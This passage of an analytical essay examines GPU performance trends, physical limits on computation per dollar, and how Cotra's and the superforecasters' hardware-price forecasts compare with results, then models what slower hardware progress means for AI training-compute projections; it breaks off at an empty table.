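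Del Sozzo and colleagues object to mixing formats this way and consider it implausible that the number of bits can keep falling. They find that the FP16 speed of NVIDIA's fastest GPUs still doubled every 1.3 years from 2007 to 2025, but this includes the one-time jumps from FP16 hardware and tensor cores. For all datacenter GPUs, they find that FP16 speed per dollar doubles every two years. Epoch's spending-weighted doubling time, from a trend fitted to all twelve quarters from 2023 to 2025, lengthens from 1.7 years to about two if one counts the GB300 at its 8-bit speed.

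### Heat and power

GPUs have also become faster by using more electricity. Maximum power rose from 400 watts for the A100 to 700 for the H100 and 1,200 for the B200. The eightfold gain in FP16 speed therefore combines a threefold rise in power with a 2.7-fold rise in speed per watt. Efficiency doubled every 2.8 years, much more slowly than the doubling every 1.6 years that Del Sozzo and colleagues find for NVIDIA's top GPUs since 2007.

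Removing the heat is difficult but still possible. The B200 spreads its heat over two dies, so it draws about 0.7 watts per square millimetre, less than the H100's 0.86. But the 72 GPUs in a GB300 rack can together draw about 100 kilowatts. The rack needs liquid cooling, and NVIDIA has added energy storage to smooth the swings in power demand when all the GPUs start or stop work at once. Adding more dies at the same efficiency would increase power use in proportion.

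Electricity is still a small part of the cost of computation. Ho and colleagues calculate that running an H100 at full power for five years costs about $3,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a tenth of its 2023 purchase price. If hardware became ten times cheaper and energy efficiency stayed the same, electricity would make up half the total. Any further fall in hardware prices could then at most halve the cost of computation.

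### The memory gap

A processor can't work on numbers that haven't arrived from memory. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the memory bandwidth of NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs has doubled every 3.4 years and their FP16 speed every 1.4 years. The amount of arithmetic a chip can do for each byte it reads has therefore doubled about every 2.5 years.

When a language model writes text for one user, the chip has to read essentially all of the model's parameters for each new word or part of a word. It does about two operations with each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. In a 16-bit format each parameter takes two bytes, so the chip does about one operation per byte it reads. An H100 reads 3.35 trillion bytes per second, which limits it to about 3.35 trillion operations per second on this task, or about 0.3% of its peak.

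Serving many users at once solves much of the problem, because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. The table gives the number of users at which reading the parameters takes as long as the arithmetic. It leaves out the time spent reading other data, such as the stored record of each conversation, which the chip must read separately for each user.

| GPU and format | Peak speed, trillion FLOP/s | Bandwidth, TB/s | Users needed |
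|---|---|---|---|
| A100, FP16 | 312 | 1.56 | 200 |
| H100, FP16 | 989 | 3.35 | 295 |
| B200, FP16 | 2,500 | 8 | 313 |
| Blackwell Ultra, FP4 | 15,000 | 8 | about 470 |

The B200's memory bandwidth nearly kept pace with its 16-bit arithmetic, rising 2.4-fold over the H100 while arithmetic throughput rose 2.5-fold. Its two dies have more edge for attaching memory, and it has eight memory stacks to the H100's five. Blackwell Ultra widened the gap between arithmetic and bandwidth again by increasing only arithmetic.

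Peak FLOP/s therefore overstates progress for work that waits on memory, while training, which processes many examples at once, gets closer to the peak.

Reading from memory also takes far more energy than arithmetic. Ho and colleagues estimate about 5 picojoules to read one bit from main memory and 0.15 picojoules for an FP16 operation, so reading a 16-bit number takes as much energy as about 500 operations. A program that reuses little of its data would therefore still use most of that energy even with a perfectly efficient arithmetic unit.

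### A ceiling from transistor size

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, a 2022 model by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, predicts that GPUs of the current type will stop getting faster between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in FP32, excluding tensor cores. That is only about 2 to 17 times NVIDIA's preliminary figure for the H100 on the same basis, 6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

The model is a regression on 1,948 GPUs from 2006 to 2021. Two variables, the number of cores and the "process size" in nanometres, explain 95% of the variation in speed. Doubling the cores raises predicted speed by 89%, and halving the process size raises it by 32%. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu then extend both trends until each reaches a limit. For process size, they assume a hard boundary at 0.7 nm, close to the width of a silicon atom, and expect most designs to stop somewhat above it. After that, GPUs can improve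 only by using fewer transistors per core, down to about 600,000, which is around the lowest number in past GPUs. The median dates for reaching the two limits are 2030 and 2033.

The model's biggest weakness is that it uses the number in a node's name as the process size. The justification is evidence that this number used to track the smallest dimension of a transistor. But if it still did, TSMC's move from "5 nm" in 2020 to "2 nm" in 2025 should have increased density 6.25 times, and logic density only about doubled. imec's 0.7 nm node class, planned for 2033, still has gates 42 nm apart. The names could therefore reach the model's boundary on schedule while transistors remain much larger than an atom. But if density keeps growing slowly, GPUs may improve more slowly than the model predicts long before any atomic limit.

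The model also leaves out most of the recent sources of growth, including tensor cores, shorter number formats and stacked chips. Its treatment of larger GPUs is more defensible, since Hobbhahn and Besiroglu argue that larger GPUs improve speed but not price-performance. When they fitted the model to typical GPUs instead of the best ones, it predicted a higher maximum, even though the physical limit should be the same for both. This discrepancy should reduce confidence in the exact ceiling. In the LessWrong discussion of *Predicting GPU Performance*, they say they had wanted to forecast FLOP/s per dollar but found prices too hard to predict.

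### A ceiling from energy

Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end* explains that smaller transistors need less energy to switch, but that thermodynamics limits how far this energy can fall. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit must release at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, and a transistor needs 10 to 100 times that much to keep random heat from corrupting its data.

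Ho and colleagues use this to estimate the most efficient processor that conventional technology could produce. They add the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

They give each quantity a range and sample the ranges many times.

| Quantity, for a 4-bit operation | Range |
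|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Transistors switched, and wires charged | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance per metre | 20 to 200 picofarads |
| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nm |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The central estimate of the efficiency ceiling is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. Assuming that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, this equals 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FP16 operations per joule, about 200 times the H100's efficiency. The estimate has a standard deviation of 0.7 powers of ten, so a ceiling anywhere from 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency is reasonably likely. The B200 is already about 1.5 times as efficient as the H100. If efficiency keeps improving at the pace from the A100 to the B200, it will reach the central estimate in about 20 years.

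This ceiling also limits computation per dollar. If hardware were free and electricity cost 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a processor at the central estimate would do about 10²² FP16 operations per dollar. An H100 running at its peak for five years does about 5 × 10¹⁸ per dollar of hardware and electricity. The gap is a factor of about 2,000, or 11 doublings. If efficiency keeps improving, hardware cost will therefore probably be a tighter limit than energy for a long time.

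Wires matter more than transistors in this model, but its estimate of wire length is rough. Ho and colleagues infer today's wire length from the H100's power consumption by assuming 1 volt, although they put the usual voltage at about 0.7. Energy depends on the square of the voltage, so the lower figure would make the inferred wires about twice as long and lower the ceiling by up to half. The model also counts only wires inside the arithmetic unit, so it is optimistic for programs that often read from main memory.

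In other ways the ceiling may be too low. It doesn't apply to reversible logic, which recovers most of the energy in a switched transistor instead of losing it as heat. It also leaves out analog computing, optical connections and designs that compute inside the memory. Ho and colleagues consider reversible logic very hard to build in ordinary digital chips, but none of these approaches violates a law of physics.

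### Can new sources keep replacing old ones?

The best reason to doubt these ceilings is that engineers have repeatedly found new sources of growth when old ones ran out. When clock speeds stopped rising, chipmakers added parallel units. They then introduced FP16 hardware in 2016, tensor cores in 2017, sparsity in 2020, FP8 in 2022, and both FP4 and the two-die package in 2024. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, Merritt relays Dally's view that each new processor now requires inventing and validating "fresh ingredients", whereas engineers used to rely on the physics of ever smaller and faster chips. A 2015 forecast based only on the remaining potential of known sources would have been far too low.

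Tom's Hardware objects that human ingenuity seems too unpredictable to base a law on. This is a fair criticism of Huang's law as a forecast, though unpredictability could also mean faster progress than expected. A more specific problem is that several of the recent gains were unusually large and came from changes that can't be repeated, such as the move from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers.

Doubling computation per dollar every two years for another decade would mean a 32-fold gain. Transistors would contribute little if their cost stays flat. Selling GPUs at their direct production cost would have given buyers about 3.6 times as much computation per dollar in the year to January 2024. For a buyer who needs a fixed number of bits, the remaining factor of nine would have to come from removing nearly all of the tenfold overhead around the multipliers. Neither the full price cut nor the full reduction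 in overhead is realistic. Going from four bits to one could supply another factor of four, but only for models that tolerate the lower precision. At fixed precision, another decade of doubling every two years would therefore probably require at least one large source of improvement that current chips don't use.

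## Predictions of the price of computation, compared with results

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, predicted that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. Two years later, a group of experienced forecasters expected each halving to take 4.1 years. Cotra's rate is closer to the results so far, but both forecasts started from outdated prices, and that error has mattered more than the difference in rates.

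The two forecasts are for the total FLOP that a dollar buys over a chip's working life, not for FLOP/s per dollar. If the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, computation per dollar doubles in the same time.

### Cotra's choice of 2.5 years

Cotra needed a price forecast as far as 2100 for a report on when someone could afford to train an AI system that would transform the economy. She had evidence that computation per dollar had doubled about every 3.5 years in the decade to 2018, much more slowly than before. AI Impacts had found a similar contrast. Its longest series of FLOPS per dollar, which starts in the 1940s, rose tenfold every 7.7 years, or doubled every 2.3 years, which is close to the rate Cotra chose.

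Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes Cotra's reasons for her forecast. Cotra thought the recent trend was probably more informative than older data and fairly likely to reflect diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. But the older trend had lasted much longer and continued through more than one change of hardware, so she didn't think she should extrapolate from ten slow years to the next eighty. A technical adviser also told her that the improvement from NVIDIA's V100 to its new A100 suggested a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years.

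She also expected a one-time gain of about sixfold within five to ten years, as chipmakers designed chips specifically for AI. Moving data accounted for 70–80% of a GPU's cost, and keeping memory closer to the arithmetic could cut the total cost to a third. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would provide the remaining factor of two.

A sixfold gain on top of a doubling every 3.5 years gives an average doubling time of 2.4 years over two decades. Over eight decades the average is 3.1 years, because the sixfold gain happens only once. Cotra's forecast therefore requires some new source of improvement to keep up the 2.5-year pace after about 2040. She mentioned optical computing, three-dimensional circuits, reversible computing, quantum computing and improvements nobody had thought of yet.

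Of all the numbers in her report, Cotra called those in this forecast "the most likely to be knowably mistaken". She had not read the chip industry's own forecasts or interviewed any hardware experts, and thought that talking to one could easily change her mind. She considered the forecast most plausible until about 2040 and probably wrong after that.

### The tenfold correction of 2022

Cotra originally estimated that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020. Two doublings in five years gave 4 × 10¹⁷ for 2025. In 2022 she raised the starting point for three reasons:

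- The A100, which came out just after her report, did 2 to 3 times as much computation per dollar as the V100 she had used.
- She had used a public rental price of about $1 an hour, but large companies paid 2 to 3 times less.
- She had assumed that AI training used a third of a chip's peak speed, and the share had since risen to about half.

The midpoints of her ranges give a correction of 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, or about 9.4. This raised the forecast for 2025 to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. The low and high ends would give forecasts of 2.4 × 10¹⁸ and 5.4 × 10¹⁸.

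She did not change the 2.5-year doubling time. At that rate, her factor-of-9.4 error about the price of computation in 2020 equals eight years of progress.

### The tournament's forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The institute recruited 169 people, including 80 superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each question relevant to Cotra's model.

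One question was about the lowest price of a gigaFLOP/s (a billion FLOP/s) on a widely used processor at the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Hadshar and her colleagues at the institute converted the answers into Cotra's units. The superforecasters' median for 2024 was 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, with a 90% range of 3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸. Their medians for 2024 and 2050 imply that the price halves every 4.1 years, with a range of 2.6 to 7.5 years.

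Participants worked in teams, each of which summarized its arguments in writing. In arguing for a slowdown, teams noted that prices had fallen more slowly since 2010, and one cited the "More Moore" chapter of a 2021 industry roadmap as evidence that Moore's law was faltering. Teams also mentioned physical limits in manufacturing, limits to how much work chips can do in parallel, and the tendency of research to get harder once the easy discoveries are gone. Some argued that a war over Taiwan, a global recession or a shortage of rare materials could slow progress.

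None of the rationales that Hadshar quotes mentions late process nodes at Intel, TSMC or Samsung. The closest is one team's remark that moving chip manufacturing to the United States could take decades, so trouble over Taiwan could stop costs from falling. Intel's delays were well known by 2022, but leaving them out probably did little harm to the forecast, because TSMC, which made the A100, had no comparable delay.

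Some of the other arguments have matched the results poorly. One team thought there might be little demand for more efficient chips, but in 2026 buyers still wanted more AI chips than the industry could make. Another suggested that designers might stop raising FLOP/s and improve memory instead. The GB300 only partly fits this, because it gained memory and 4-bit speed but no 8-bit speed.

Teams that expected lower prices pointed to the historical gain of about tenfold per decade, or a doubling every three years. They also thought new technology might suddenly lower prices, and that costs would fall as the effects of the pandemic faded.

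The most damaging problem was faulty data. One team reported that five of its eight forecasters had relied on it. Many had used only an outdated Wikipedia article, so they predicted higher prices for 2024 than buyers could already get in 2022.

This can also distort the implied halving time. If the price halves every 4.1 years, a dollar would buy 5.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in 2050. If the superforecasters meant to predict that figure, but the true starting point was twice as high as they thought, they were predicting a halving about every five years. If they instead chose a growth rate and applied it to an incorrect baseline, they were predicting a halving every 4.1 years.

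### Two different questions

Cotra predicted the price that a large AI company would pay, while the superforecasters predicted the retail price when a chip is released. Her prediction was also for a date one year later. Multiplying the tournament's median by 2.5 for the bulk discount and by 1.18 for a year of growth gives 2.1 × 10¹⁸. Cotra's figure is still 1.8 times as high, so these two differences account for roughly two-thirds of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

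The rates differ partly for a similar reason. Cotra included improvements that help only machine learning, such as shorter number formats. The tournament's question was about arithmetic in general, so its participants had no reason to count them. Hadshar attributes the short-run difference to this, and the long-run difference to disagreement about how likely it was that a technology such as optical computing would make computation much cheaper.

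### From a chip's price to FLOP per dollar

Scoring these forecasts requires the same unit for real chips:

FLOP per dollar = (peak FLOP/s × seconds in use × utilisation) ÷ price

Utilisation is a chip's average speed as a share of its peak speed. *My picture of the present in AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, uses a utilisation of 40% to estimate how much computation the largest recent training runs required.

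An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s in FP16 and cost about $26,000 in 2025. Over three years, or 94.7 million seconds, at 40% utilisation, it would perform 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ per dollar. The other rows of the table multiply this figure by Epoch AI's price-performance ratios for the end of 2025, including one based on what Google pays its manufacturing partner for a TPU v6e.

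| Hardware | Relative to H100 | FLOP per dollar | Compared with Cotra's 3.8 × 10¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 at $26,000 | 1.00 | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 0.38 |
| GB200, per GPU | 1.76 | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ | 0.67 |
| Average dollar spent, late 2025 | 2.32 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 0.88 |
| TPU v6e at Google's cost | 5.88 | 8.5 × 10¹⁸ | 2.2 |

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The next table changes one at a time for the H100.

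| Assumption changed | FLOP per dollar | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.44 × 10¹⁸ | – |
| Utilisation of 33% | 1.20 × 10¹⁸ | −17% |
| Utilisation of 50% | 1.80 × 10¹⁸ | +25% |
| Two years of use | 0.96 × 10¹⁸ | −33% |
| Five years of use | 2.40 × 10¹⁸ | +67% |
| Electricity for the chip | 1.35 × 10¹⁸ | −7% |
| Electricity for the whole site | 1.25 × 10¹⁸ | −13% |
| Price in 2020 dollars | 1.79 × 10¹⁸ | +24% |
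| 8-bit numbers | 2.88 × 10¹⁸ | +100% |

The electricity rows assume 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. An H100 draws 700 watts, but a site with about 200,000 of them uses 300 megawatts, according to the LessWrong discussion, or 1,500 watts per chip including servers, networking and cooling. At that rate, electricity costs about $3,900 per chip over three years. It matters more for Google, because Google pays much less for its chips.

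A GPU's lifetime is the hardest input to choose. A GPU usually still works after three years, but its owner replaces it when a newer one does the same work so cheaply that the old one no longer justifies its space and power. Rapid progress therefore shortens a chip's useful life, while a shortage like the one in 2026 lengthens it.

Together, these choices change the result by more than the gap between the forecasts. An H100 delivers 7.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, almost exactly the tournament's median, if it is used for two years at 33% utilisation and the cost includes electricity for the whole site. It delivers 7.4 × 10¹⁸, about twice Cotra's forecast, if it is used for five years at 50% utilisation with 8-bit numbers and the cost is in 2020 dollars.

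### How the forecasts did

The fairest test of each forecast uses its own assumptions. Cotra assumed about 50% utilisation and used 2020 dollars. On those terms, and with three years of use, a GB200 provides 3.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, compared with her forecast of 3.8 × 10¹⁸. The average dollar spent in late 2025 bought about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, counting the GB300 at its 8-bit speed rather than its 4-bit speed.

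The method is less precise than the close match suggests, because assuming two years of use instead of three would lower the GB200's figure to 2.6 × 10¹⁸. Google also paid far less than Cotra expected any company to pay. Still, an error of less than a factor of two in either direction is a good result for a number she trusted so little. Much of that accuracy came from the correction in 2022, since her original forecast of 4 × 10¹⁷ was too low by a factor of nearly ten.

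The tournament's forecasts were for the end of 2024, in 2021 dollars. NVIDIA was then selling the GB200, which provided about 3.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per 2021 dollar at 40% utilisation. This is four times the superforecasters' median and twice the top of their range. Even the A100, on sale since 2020, provided about 1.1 × 10¹⁸, which is above their median forecast for the best chip of 2024. The question was about a processor's full speed, and using that instead of 40% utilisation would make the forecast look worse.

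These figures use tensor cores, which the forecasters may not have had in mind. At its ordinary FP32 speed, an H100 would provide only about 9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per dollar, but the question asked for the cheapest widely used processor, which in FP32 is a gaming card. In 2023 Hadshar compared the forecasts with Epoch's estimate for the best-value GPU, about 4.2 × 10¹⁸, and found it outside the tournament's 90% range. The estimate was already slightly above Cotra's forecast for 2025.

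Predicted rates of change in price are easier to score than predicted price levels, because assumptions about lifetime and utilisation cancel out when they are the same for every chip.

| Measure | Actual gain | At 2.5 years per doubling | At 4.1 years per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to B200, FP16, 2020–2024 | 2.8× | 3.0× | 2.0× |
| Average dollar, Q1 2023 to Q4 2025 | 2.5× | 2.1× | 1.6× |

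Both results are closer to Cotra's rate, which also matches the trend across all GPUs in Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance*. The superforecasters' rate seems to fit general arithmetic better, since Coyle and Hampton found that FP32 computation per dollar doubled only every 3.7 years after 2015. Much of the disagreement about the rate so far may be about whether to count tensor cores and shorter number formats.

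Most of the sixfold gain Cotra predicted from specialised chips also happened, though not in the form she described. According to the LessWrong discussion, 8-bit arithmetic is probably now the standard for training the largest models, and GPUs do far more arithmetic for each byte they read from memory. But NVIDIA kept part of the saving as profit instead of passing it on to its customers.

### A small error in hardware, a large one in algorithms

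Besides hardware prices, Cotra's model included algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Forecasters multiply computation by the resulting gain in efficiency to get what they call effective compute.

Crox (2025), in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, compared recent data with a 2023 model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which built on Cotra's. Using Epoch's figures, Crox found that each year hardware was becoming 35–60% more cost-effective and algorithms about three times as efficient. Effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in Davidson's original model.

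In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) uses Crox's comparison to judge Cotra's forecast too. He gives somewhat different totals, 10.7-fold growth against an expected 3.6-fold, but agrees that the gap came from algorithms. Cotra and Davidson expected algorithmic gains of about 30% a year, and the data showed 200%. Their forecasts of hardware prices and companies' willingness to spend were close.

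Compounded over five years, the error in the algorithm forecast is much larger than the error in the hardware forecast. Cotra's 2.5-year doubling time for hardware is equivalent to growth of 32% a year, or a factor of 4.0 over five years. Crox's range of 35% to 60% a year gives a factor of 4.5 to 10.5, so her hardware forecast was too low by a factor of between 1.1 and 2.6. For algorithms, 30% a year gives a factor of 3.7 over five years, while 200% a year gives 243, so that forecast was too low by a factor of 65.

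Cotra based her algorithm forecast mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 model halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. She then slowed the rate because she thought researchers improve faster on a narrow test than on a broad goal. Alexander argues that the reverse happened, because efficiency rises fastest on difficult tasks with much left to improve, and classifying images had become easy. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Cotra about hardware but more optimistic about algorithms. Their answers to a question about image classifiers implied a halving every 1.6 years, or 54% a year, which was still far too slow.

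Algorithmic progress is much harder to measure than chip prices, so the factor of 65 is imprecise. Crox notes that Epoch had few data points, combined different tests and could not fully separate better algorithms from better training data. Some improvements also work for only one family of models. But even at 50% a year, the rate in Crox's most conservative scenario, Cotra's forecast for algorithms would have been too low by a factor of two after five years. That error is larger than the hardware error at the 35% rate Crox preferred.

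The hardware range also needs care, because Epoch reported that training runs used 4.6 times as much computation each year for 2.6 times as much money, which implies that computation per dollar grew 77% a year, not 35%. Longer training runs could explain part of the difference. A company that runs the same chips for twice as long gets twice the computation for one training run, even if chip prices don't fall. Alexander notes that Cotra and Davidson left the length of training runs out of their models.

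### What five years can show about 2050

Cotra's forecast and the tournament's are still fairly close today, but they separate when extended. Cotra's spreadsheet includes a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar, which her trend reaches around 2070. The superforecasters made no prediction beyond 2050, so the last figure for them is an extrapolation at the same rate.

| Year | Cotra, FLOP per dollar | Tournament trend, FLOP per dollar | Ratio |
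|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 8.3 × 10¹⁷ | 5 |
| 2030 | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ | 8 |
| 2040 | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ | 23 |
| 2050 | 3.9 × 10²¹ | 5.7 × 10¹⁹ | 69 |
| 2100 | 10²⁴ (ceiling) | 2.7 × 10²³ | 4 |

The results to 2025 partly settle the difference in starting points, in Cotra's favour. They are weaker evidence about the rates, which imply gains that differ by a factor of only 1.7 over five years. The timing of a single chip generation can produce a gap of that size, since the B200 improved FP16 speed per dollar far more than the H100 had. From 2020 to 2030, the rates imply gains of 16-fold and 5.4-fold, a difference that would be hard to attribute to timing.

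Even a clear result in 2030 would be weak evidence about 2050. Cotra predicted fast progress in the 2020s partly because of one-time gains from specialised chips, and she could be right about them but wrong about later progress. The superforecasters could have been wrong about 2024 because of a bad Wikipedia article, but they could still be right that physical limits will slow progress later. According to Alexander, Marius Hobbhahn, whose GPU model predicts a limit around 2030, criticised Cotra's model for treating the halving time as a fixed number instead of a range that changes over time.

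The blogger nostalgebraist objected more broadly that the whole model amounts to assuming that Moore's law (here, the fall in the price of computation) continues indefinitely. Alexander replied that this is one background assumption among many and has hardly mattered so far. That is a fair defence of the forecast up to 2025, but the price trend matters more the further ahead one forecasts.

That assumption could fail once computation reaches Ho and colleagues' energy limit, about 10²² FP16 operations per dollar even with free hardware. Cotra's trend reaches the limit around 2053, and the tournament's around 2081. Uncertainty in the limit could move Cotra's date about six years earlier or later. Progress at 16 bits beyond the limit would require cheaper electricity or a different kind of computer, and chip prices from the 2020s can't show whether anyone will build one.

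## What slower hardware progress does to forecasts of AI compute

If computation per dollar doubles every four years instead of every two, AI developers will have less compute (computing power) than many forecasters expect. How much less depends mainly on spending. Slower hardware progress delays a given amount of compute by months while budgets more than double every year, but can delay it by decades once budgets stop growing.

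### Two ways to break compute down

The usual breakdown starts from money:

training FLOP = cost of the cluster × FLOP/s per dollar × utilisation × length of the run

Many forecasts shorten the formula to spending times computation per dollar. This works if "spending" means the cost of the training run, which rises with the run's length. If it means the price of the cluster, the group of linked chips that trains the model, run length has to be a separate factor. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation performs about 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three and a half months, and twice that in seven months with no extra chips. But runs can't keep getting longer, because a developer who trains for three years may finish behind a rival who started later on better chips.

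The other breakdown starts from silicon. It comes from a reply to Nesov (2025), *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the forum LessWrong:

training FLOP = chip area produced × FLOP/s per mm² × share used in the run × length of the run

The reply put annual growth at 1.65-fold for area, 1.35-fold for speed per area and 1.5-fold for the share used, which multiply to about 3.3-fold.

Speed per dollar depends on profit margins as well as hardware progress. It rose much faster than speed per square millimetre from the H100 to the B200 because NVIDIA charged less per square millimetre of silicon. A forecaster who extends the trend in speed per dollar is partly forecasting NVIDIA's prices.

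The silicon version avoids that problem, but its single growth rate doesn't show factory limits separately. The area devoted to AI can grow quickly while AI companies take over wafers that would have gone into phones and PCs. According to the reply's 2025 estimate, AI used only 5–10% of TSMC's leading-node capacity. Once AI has most of that capacity, the area can grow only as fast as foundries build factories. The share used in one run is also capped at 100%.

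### A hundredfold increase

Suppose a developer wants 100 times as much training compute, with run length and utilisation fixed. If spending grows by a factor s each year and computation per dollar doubles every T years, then

years needed = ln 100 ÷ (ln s + ln 2 ÷ T)

The table uses Epoch AI's recent doubling time of 1.7 years, a slower one of 3 years, and the tournament's 4.1 years.

| Spending | T = 1.7 years | T = 3 years | T = 4.1 years |
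|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.5-fold a year | 3.5 years | 4.0 years | 4.2 years |
| Grows 10% a year | 9.2 years | 14 years | 17 years |
| Flat | 11 years | 20 years | 27 years |

The slowest rate of hardware progress delays the developer by nine months compared with the fastest if budgets grow quickly, and by 16 years if budgets stay flat. The hardware rate therefore matters most in forecasts that run past the end of the spending boom. It already matters to anyone on a fixed budget, such as a university laboratory.

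### When the money runs out

When hardware progress slows, developers have to raise spending faster to keep compute growing at a given pace, so they reach the limit of what they can afford sooner. The table does not include this effect.

A 2022 projection included this effect. It started from the trend in training compute for notable models, which had doubled every six months since about 2010 and every 20 months before that, roughly the pace of Moore's law. The researchers assumed that the fast growth would last another 8 to 18 years and then return to the earlier rate.

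| Scenario | Weight | Years for the cost of computation to fall tenfold | Extra years from specialised chips | Fast growth lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow hardware | 75% | 12 | almost none | 8 years |
| Middle | 20% | 7 | 3 | 12 years |
| Fast hardware | 5% | 4 | 6 | 18 years |

If AI compute doubles every six months, it quadruples every year. In the slow scenario, that requires spending to grow 3.3-fold a year, or about 14,000-fold over eight years. In the fast scenario, spending has to grow only 2.25-fold a year, or about 17,000-fold over 12 years. Specialised chips account for the remaining six years. Spending therefore reaches nearly the same limit in both scenarios, but sooner when hardware improves slowly.

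Without gains from better algorithms, the projection had training compute passing the median of Cotra's requirements for transformative AI in 2046, with a 95% range of 2039 to 2060. It is too early to test the projected slowdown to the pace of Moore's law, but training compute has so far grown faster than projected. The researchers projected that the largest training run of 2025 would use 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and at most 1.4 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, used about 5 × 10²⁶.

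Our World in Data reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimated training compute so far, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is less than twice the figure for Grok 4, the previous year's record, while Epoch's trend since 2020 is growth of about fivefold a year. This could be an early sign of a slowdown, but about half of notable models, including many of the newest leading ones, have no estimate.

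### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

Nesov applies the same reasoning to particular clusters.

| Year | Cluster | FLOP/s, 16-bit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s (GPT-4) | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | – |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell GPUs (Abilene, Texas) | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | projected | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |
| 2030 | projected | – | $770 billion |

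From 2022 to 2026, the speed of the largest training systems grew about 3.55-fold a year. Between the 2024 and 2026 systems, cost, including buildings, power and networking, grew 2.35-fold a year, and computation per dollar grew about 1.4-fold. Nesov considers $140 billion for one system borderline plausible and $770 billion implausible unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. If funding stops growing after 2028, compute will grow only 1.4-fold a year, as fast as computation per dollar. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022–2028 would then take 22 years, until about 2050.

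That date depends almost entirely on how fast computation per dollar grows. If it doubles every 1.7 years, the second 2,000-fold increase takes 19 years. If it doubles every three years, the increase takes 33 years. At the tournament's rate, it would take 45 years and finish in 2073.

One of several objections in replies to the essay was that NVIDIA's margins would mostly disappear in a slump, cutting the cost of a data centre by 30–60%. Nesov answered that even a 60% cut would save only 2.8 of the 22.5 years. The cut would also come early, making the later slowdown look sharper. The reply that proposed the silicon breakdown expected compute to grow about 1.56-fold a year after the boom, with chip production growing 1.3-fold and speed per area 1.2-fold, so that growth would slow by a factor of 2.8 instead of 3.7. The two sides ended up close, because budgets rising 10% a year and computation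 per dollar rising 40% give almost the same total.

The assumption that speed per area grows 20% a year seems somewhat generous. Logic density at TSMC rose only about 15% a year from N7 to N2, so designers would have to supply the rest.

Spending on AI compute has not levelled off so far. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI also finds that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. But another two years of fourfold growth would take Anthropic's spending from about $40 billion a year to $640 billion. These figures are a company's total costs, not the price of one cluster, but they suggest that funding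 will limit growth at about the same time as Nesov expects.

### Would flat budgets slow the chips too?

Nesov's calculation assumes that computation per dollar keeps improving at the same rate after spending stops growing. Another commenter objected that this rate comes from ever larger research budgets. If chip sales stop growing, so will funding for chip research, and hardware progress might nearly stop.

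Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more and more researchers, which supports part of this. If that pattern holds, progress under constant research budgets would keep slowing, but it wouldn't halt immediately, because a constant number of researchers would still find improvements.

Two replies weaken the objection. Semiconductor research takes many years to reach products, so the unusually large budgets of the 2020s could still be producing improvements in the 2030s. Phones and other electronics could also fund some of the work on smaller transistors. But it is still unclear who would pay for steady 40% annual growth through 2050, so that rate under flat budgets is more realistic as an optimistic case than as a central estimate. If the rate fell to the tournament's 18% a year, a hundredfold increase would take 27 years, compared with about 14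 at Nesov's rate.

### Cotra's model with the tournament's numbers

Hadshar and her colleagues tested how much such inputs matter by putting the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model. The percentages are the model's probabilities that someone could afford enough compute to train transformative AI by each date.

| Inputs | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
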